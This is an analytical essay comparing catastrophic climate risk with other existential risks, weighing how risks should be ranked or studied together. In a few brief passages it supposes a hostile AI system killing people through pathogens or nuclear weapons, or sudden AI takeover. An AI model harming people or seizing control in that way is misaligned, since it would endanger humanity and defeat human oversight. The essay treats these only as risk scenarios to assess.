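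None of this means that 3°C of warming would itself be a global catastrophe. Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* accuses climate advocates of having moved "the locus of catastrophe from five to three degrees" as projections improved. The charge does not quite fit Kemp and colleagues, who define catastrophe by the harm done, not by temperature. The lower of their two thresholds is the loss of a tenth of humanity along with severe disruption of vital systems such as food. That would mean 800 million deaths, more than two and a half times Bressler's most extreme figure.

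Kemp and colleagues give several reasons to worry about deaths on that scale. Changes in climate played a part in the fall or transformation of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. They think warming could also set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics, or strain so many systems that they fail together. Finally, a hotter world could be less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Halstead accepts that last point and gives it as one of the reasons climate change matters to longtermists.

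Their research agenda covers whether climate change could drive a mass extinction, how it could cause death and illness on a massive scale, how vulnerable societies are to the chains of harm it might set off, and how researchers can combine these answers, together with other global dangers, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They also proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. The panel had published fourteen special reports by 2022, none on that subject, though a report on tipping points had been suggested for its next cycle.

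### Three numbers and what they assume

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* explains that this range is narrower than the 1.5°C to 4.5°C that scientists had used since about the 1970s. Kemp and colleagues nevertheless give an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C.

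This is a pessimistic reading. A likely range contains at least 66% of the probability, so at most 34% lies outside it. An even split would put at most 17% above 4°C, and less above 4.5°C. The 18% figure therefore requires most of the remaining probability to lie above the range. Kemp and colleagues do describe the distribution as "heavy tailed", with very high values more probable than very low ones.

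Today, 30 million people, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast, live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. By around 2070, some 2 billion could. This estimate uses SSP3-7.0, a standard climate scenario that assumes rival countries, fast population growth and 7.0 watts per square metre of extra heating. Kemp and colleagues put warming in that scenario at 2.8°C by about 2070. The United Nations now expects the same warming by 2100 on current policies, so it could well happen, but about thirty years later and perhaps with fewer people living in the affected places.

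The third is about food. In any given year, the chance that the four main maize-producing regions lose more than 10% of their production rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. That means about an even chance of at least one such loss in a decade at 2°C, and a loss nearly every year at 4°C. Halstead cites projections that people will on average eat more than today even at 4°C, because farms will become more productive. Both could be right, because average harvests can grow even as the bad years, when people starve, get worse.

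### The exchange in PNAS

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that scientists had neglected them. The two highest-emission scenarios, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts, although many researchers now think these scenarios are implausible. Burgess et al. also thought SSP3-7.0 was implausible, because it assumes that the world in 2100 will rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy. They preferred SSP2-4.5 as a realistic high case. The IPCC associates it with 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming.

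They also argued that alarm has harmed people. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers, which contributed to an economic crisis. In an international survey of young people, 45% said thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives.

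Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios does not measure how much researchers have studied catastrophe. A scenario specifies what people emit, but researchers cannot learn from it whether food systems or governments would hold up. The health review supports this point. A field can run thousands of simulations of a very hot world and still have few papers on mass death. But Burgess and colleagues were right that climate scientists have not avoided studying high emissions.

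The reply conceded that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 looked unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could still result if the Earth responded more strongly than expected or if lower emissions continued for longer. Most models stop at 2100, so they don't show the second possibility.

In their reply, Kemp and colleagues described five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they wrote, the chance of catastrophe in at least one layer is still 5%. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, called this a simple error, because multiplying the five 1% chances together gives 1 in 10 billion.

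The two calculations make different assumptions. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If all five layers must fail, Pielke is right. Neither assumption fits the climate very well. High emissions kill people only if the Earth warms and the warming harms them, so a failure in the first layer is not a catastrophe by itself. But a fragile society could collapse under fairly modest warming, without bad luck in every layer. The 99% was only an illustration, so the 5% is not an estimate of the actual risk.

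Pielke also doubted that frightening research leads to good policy. Kemp and colleagues had credited studies of nuclear winter with encouraging disarmament, but Pielke quoted the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration had used nuclear winter to justify its arms build-up.

### Where projections stand in 2026

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The agency's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

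The forecast that 80,000 Hours used in 2024 has therefore held up, but its expectation of further progress looks more doubtful. Climate Action Tracker reports that government action has essentially stalled for five years, and that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are now reversing some of their earlier action. Its range of projected warming also extends past Kemp and colleagues' 3°C threshold. It notes that temperatures would keep rising after 2100 on current policies, which supports Kemp and colleagues' complaint about the usual 2100 cutoff.

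Emissions growth has slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year after that, and emissions were roughly flat in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Growth this slow makes the highest-emissions scenarios harder to defend. The most optimistic scenarios are also out of date. According to a UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), new pathways are replacing the IPCC's old ones, and even in the best of them, warming now peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C.

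Even with lower emissions, the climate could still pass some tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or irreversible. The break-up of ocean clouds would need about three times today's carbon dioxide, so it has become much less likely. But in one model that Kemp and colleagues cite, the West Antarctic ice sheet starts an irreversible retreat at about 2°C of warming, well below what is now expected. Halstead estimates that its collapse would raise sea levels by about 5 metres over a century. He also reports a 1–5% chance, probably an underestimate, that 4°C of warming would shut down the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe. A shutdown could weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. Such changes could ruin the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but it is much harder to see how they could kill everyone.

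### Whether uncertainty helps climate's case

Kemp and colleagues think ignorance about the worst cases is itself a reason for precaution. Nobody can assign objective probabilities to these cases, and damage probably rises faster than temperature. Kemp and colleagues suggest decision rules such as minimax, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly calls climate-driven collapse a "non-negligible risk" without estimating its probability.

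80,000 Hours accepts that underrating climate change could do more harm than overrating it, but argues that the same is true of AI and pandemics, and that a terrible surprise should be less likely from the climate because it is better modelled. Minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, does not favour prioritising climate change either, since an AI disaster or an engineered pandemic could at worst cause extinction.

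The reply is sound, but uncertainty can raise small estimates by a much larger factor than large ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 80,000 Hours has misjudged climate change and that the true risk of direct extinction is 1 in 1,000. Its overall estimate should then rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 90,000, eleven times higher. By contrast, even a 1% chance that AI is certain to cause catastrophe would raise Ord's estimate for AI only from 10% to 10.9%. The gap narrows, but the AI estimate is still about 10,000 times higher. To rank climate change first, someone would have to lower the estimate for AI drastically or find a much larger indirect risk from climate change.

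Precaution is a better argument for studying catastrophic climate change than for ranking climate change higher. Climate change as a whole receives enormous funding, but 80,000 Hours itself observes that few researchers study how it interacts with other catastrophic risks. Someone who ranks problems by the value of additional work on them could fund much of the research Kemp and colleagues propose without moving climate change up the list.

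## Whether risks should be ranked singly or studied together

80,000 Hours estimates that nearly all of the existential risk from climate change comes through other dangers, such as a war between great powers. Scoring dangers one at a time could therefore miss most of the risk from some of them. Cremer and Kemp go further and call it "the wrong question" to ask whether climate change could kill everyone by itself. They would ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world and the weak points of its societies.

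### The four determinants of risk

This view comes from disaster research, which divides risk into four determinants. The hazard is the harmful event, such as a cyclone. Exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Response is what people do about the danger, which can reduce the damage or add to it. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that wrecks a region's power supply shortly before a heatwave. The heat then kills people whom fans and air conditioning would have saved, so separate studies of cyclones and heatwaves would both underestimate the toll.

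Lists of existential risks are mostly lists of hazards. Cremer and Kemp think this leads researchers to overlook smaller hazards that hit a weak point. Toby Ord discusses supervolcanoes, for example, but a much smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure that the rest of the world relies on.

A response to one risk can create another. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. Kemp and colleagues think spraying might improve the most likely outcome while making the worst one worse. 80,000 Hours regards work that could advance solar geoengineering as potentially harmful.

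### Direct and indirect risk

A direct risk could itself cause a catastrophe, while an indirect risk, which Ord calls a "risk factor", makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody understands society or the Earth well enough to tell the two apart. Economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead, so it is hard to believe anyone can tell which disasters would leave humanity's long-term course unchanged. In practice, they argue, a risk counts as direct when someone can tell a fairly short story in which it kills everybody. AI counts as direct even though the story has gaps, and even though "risk from AI" covers many stories, some much less direct than others.

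Those who want risks studied together are right about AI. A hostile AI system would still need some means of killing people, such as a pathogen or nuclear weapons, so even the simplest AI catastrophe would involve another hazard on the list. But the system could look for a means and try another if the first failed, whereas a drought leads to nuclear war only if many people make bad decisions along the way.

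Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask how much climate change, AI and nuclear weapons each raise the overall chance of extinction. The answers could still be ranked, and they would be better than today's estimates because they would include indirect effects.

### How a cascade might run

Kemp and colleagues define three terms for these effects. A risk cascade is a chain in which one harm sets off others. Systemic risk is the potential for single failures to spread until a whole system fails, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Latent risk is dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others. For instance, if people burn all the easily reached coal and oil, a society with other sources of energy may hardly notice, but the survivors of a nuclear war could find it much harder to rebuild.

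In one possible cascade, heat causes harvests to fail, governments ban food exports, states collapse and war follows. The first link has the best support, including the projections of maize losses at 2°C and 4°C. There is also good reason to believe the second. Constantin Arnscheidt, Kemp and others note in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025) that when food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own consumers, and that these restrictions usually push world prices even higher.

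The evidence for the third link is weaker. The IPCC, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, associates climate change with the start of conflicts, particularly riots and other unrest in cities, and rates the evidence as medium. It treats climate as one of many causes, and riots are much less severe than the collapse of a state. Kemp and colleagues found a "striking overlap" between the places they expect to be hottest around 2070 and today's fragile states. They call this a rough proxy because it measures only current fragility. Some of those states could be much stronger in fifty years, and others weaker.

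War between nuclear powers is the most speculative step. 80,000 Hours mentions a suggestion that water shortages could make India and Pakistan more likely to fight over Kashmir, but says only that this "doesn't seem impossible".

It is easy to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events. If each of the four links had a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about 6% of the time. But the same war could also come about through migration, an epidemic or a financial crisis. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 6% chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 50%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why careful people can disagree so much about cascades, depending on whether they focus on how many things must go wrong along one route or on how many routes there are.

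### The rankers' reply

80,000 Hours accepts that indirect risks are real but doesn't think they greatly strengthen the case for working on climate change. In its 2024 post on the rankings, it argued that someone worried about great power war could work on it directly, for example by making an accidental nuclear launch less likely. It conceded that cutting emissions might be a better way to prevent war, but called attacking a threat as directly as possible "usually a good heuristic", especially when the indirect method already has plenty of money.

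Work on other problems has indirect benefits too. Avoiding conflict between great powers would make it easier for countries to agree on emissions. Reducing factory farming would give animal viruses fewer chances to cross into people. Anyone who counts the side benefits of climate work in a ranking would have to do the same for everything else. And people with one career or a limited budget still have to choose what to work on or fund, even if the problems are connected.

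80,000 Hours would favour working further upstream if many problems shared a cause. For example, if a company is losing income from many products for seemingly different reasons, the common cause might be its culture, and changing that might work better than fixing each product. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this applies to climate change, because there aren't many ways for humanity to go extinct. That answer is reasonable for extinction but less convincing for permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery, which also count as existential catastrophes and could come about in many more ways.

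If nuclear war carries an existential risk of 1 in 1,000, as Ord estimates, and climate change raises that risk by a tenth, then climate change indirectly adds 1 in 10,000. This matches 80,000 Hours' guess for its whole indirect contribution. It is 100 times the direct estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, so leaving out indirect effects would badly understate the risk from climate change. But it is only a thousandth of Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. The ranking therefore depends on the AI estimate. Someone who put the risk from AI at 1 in 10,000 would consider the two equal in scale, while someone who accepted anything close to Ord's estimate would still rank AI far ahead.

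The same figures help explain the preference for direct work. Ending climate change would lower the risk from nuclear war from 1.1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a cut of about 9%. An arms control agreement that achieved the same cut would surely cost less than replacing the world's energy system.

If climate change made AI more dangerous, raising a 1 in 10 risk by just a hundredth of its size, it would add 1 in 1,000 to the total risk, ten times what it would add through nuclear war. 80,000 Hours lists AI among the threats that climate change could worsen, and a poorer, more hostile world might well be worse at agreeing on limits to dangerous technology. But many of the forecasts behind AI's top ranking put the critical period within the next decade or so, before most of this century's projected warming.

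### When a catastrophe needs two causes

Separate probabilities work less well when a catastrophe has more than one necessary cause. Suppose civilisation could survive either a severe climate shock or a major war but not both. If the shock has a 20% chance, the war has a 5% chance and the two are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Preventing either would remove all of that risk, so each is responsible for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%. A table with one row per danger would have to count the same 1% twice or divide it arbitrarily.

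A funder can still compare the value of acting on each. Lowering the chance of the climate shock from 20% to 19% reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Lowering the chance of war from 5% to 4% reduces it by 0.2 points, four times as much. If both cost the same, the money should go to preventing war, but the climate measure is the better buy if it costs less than a quarter as much.

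But these values depend on what else happens. Halving the chance of war would also halve the benefit of any later work on the climate shock. The two may also not be independent. If the shock raised the chance of war to 15%, the risk of both would be 3%, and each percentage point off the chance of a shock would be worth three times as much as before. Researchers who studied climate and war separately would miss this. That is a good reason to study interactions, but not to stop ranking, since the result would be a more accurate ranking of things to do.

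### Interactions can favour AI too

The argument about interactions, which critics usually make for climate change, applies at least as well to AI. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND for the US government, concluded that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If AI made pathogens easier to engineer, as the rankers fear, and this raised Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics by a tenth, that interaction alone would add 1 in 300 to the risk from AI. This is about 33 times what the interaction with nuclear war added to the risk from climate change in the example above.

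AI could also cause a catastrophe gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer absorb them. Kasirzadeh traces how a disturbance might spread through connected systems, for instance from automated trading into the wider economy, and push them past a threshold. Kemp and colleagues want this kind of analysis for the climate. Studying every risk together in this way could put AI even further ahead in the ranking.

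Effective altruists who rank risks already make some room for problems that could contribute to extinction indirectly. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks war between great powers just below its top three problems and calls it a significant risk factor for extinction.

### What systemic research has produced

Kemp and colleagues' "integrated catastrophe assessment" would combine evidence on the climate, other dangers and how societies respond. Researchers could map causes and effects, question experts, or adapt the complex models that economists built after the financial crisis. They could then run standard disaster scenarios through the models to see where shortages appeared or which governments might ban food exports. One project of this kind had already drawn on 41 studies to map links between climate change, food insecurity, deaths, conflict and emigration. Kemp and colleagues expect such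 work to produce "rough probabilistic guides" rather than precise forecasts.

The recent research has produced better concepts but few numbers. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the world has become more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no one person understands. They illustrate the effect of connection with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Trade similarly makes up for a bad harvest in one country but can spread a much larger failure to every country. The researchers recommend looking for "leverage points" where a small effort would greatly reduce risk, and cite access to computing power as one for AI. But they say nobody has yet brought such points together across the main risks, and a funder would need that to compare them.

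Polycrisis research similarly studies how crises become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. In one model, slow stresses weaken a system until a trigger tips it into crisis. *Global systemic stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a report for the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, examines the slow stresses. In a related report, Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues apply the approach to global catastrophic risk, pointing out that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately. The distinction is useful because preventing one trigger may achieve little if the system is weak enough for another to tip it into crisis, but it doesn't show which stress a funder should relieve first.

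The RAND study comes closest to official advice. It followed a 2022 law in which Congress called for an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and it covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues name interactions among the hazards as one of four factors that change the risk, but they assess the six one at a time and chose not to focus on probabilities. That choice is understandable, since the estimates they report for the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to over 80%. Most of their recommendations are broad, such as more research and international dialogue, but they also recommend that governments draw up plans where the evidence is good enough and try to reduce the uncertainty where it isn't. By that rule, AI would come first for research but not for detailed planning, since they found little evidence or rigorous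 modelling of its likelihood or consequences.

*What could go wrong?*, an article on the blog Existential Crunch, compares several surveys of experts, including one in which the World Economic Forum asked 900 people which risks the world faces over the next two and ten years. According to the article, many of the most dangerous ways for a crisis to escalate depend on human decisions and new technology. That suggests where to look for solutions, but surveys of how worried people are do not measure how much another dollar would achieve.

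In a later review of the field, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Kemp, found that the number of studies had grown from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023, with a shift towards AI in the last decade. They don't want less research on AI, but they think the field pays surprisingly little attention to nuclear war. This gives researchers, more than donors, a priority they can use, and it rests on an argument from neglectedness that 80,000 Hours would recognise. None of this work yet provides an alternative ranking.

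### Measures against several risks

Studying risks together is most useful where one measure would help in several disasters, and food is the clearest case. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, and extreme heat could cause several major crops to fail in the same year. Food stockpiles and ways of producing food in bad conditions would save lives after any of these.

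Suppose that nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and crop failures each carry a separate 1% chance of causing a global famine. A programme that removed one of these dangers would cut the total risk of famine by about one percentage point. A food programme that prevented half of all such famines, whatever their cause, would cut it by about 1.5 points. Someone ranking the hazards singly could easily overlook the food programme, because its benefits would be spread over three entries.

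Other measures of this kind include backups for vital infrastructure and networks built in sections so that failures don't spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues also suggest central risk offices in governments to handle dangers that no single ministry is responsible for. Better relations between great powers might help with the largest number of risks, including nuclear war, climate change and a reckless race to build advanced AI.

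Open Philanthropy took an early interest in measures that would help against several risks, but its successor's main programmes in this field are for AI and biosecurity. This focus makes sense if the aim is mainly to prevent extinction. Stored food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter but would do little against an AI system that had taken control. Willis and colleagues list options for response and recovery for every other hazard they studied, but mark that category "not applicable" for AI because nobody knows what form a catastrophe would take. Food resilience therefore appeals most to people who doubt the high estimates of AI risk, or who care most about disasters that would kill much of humanity but leave survivors.
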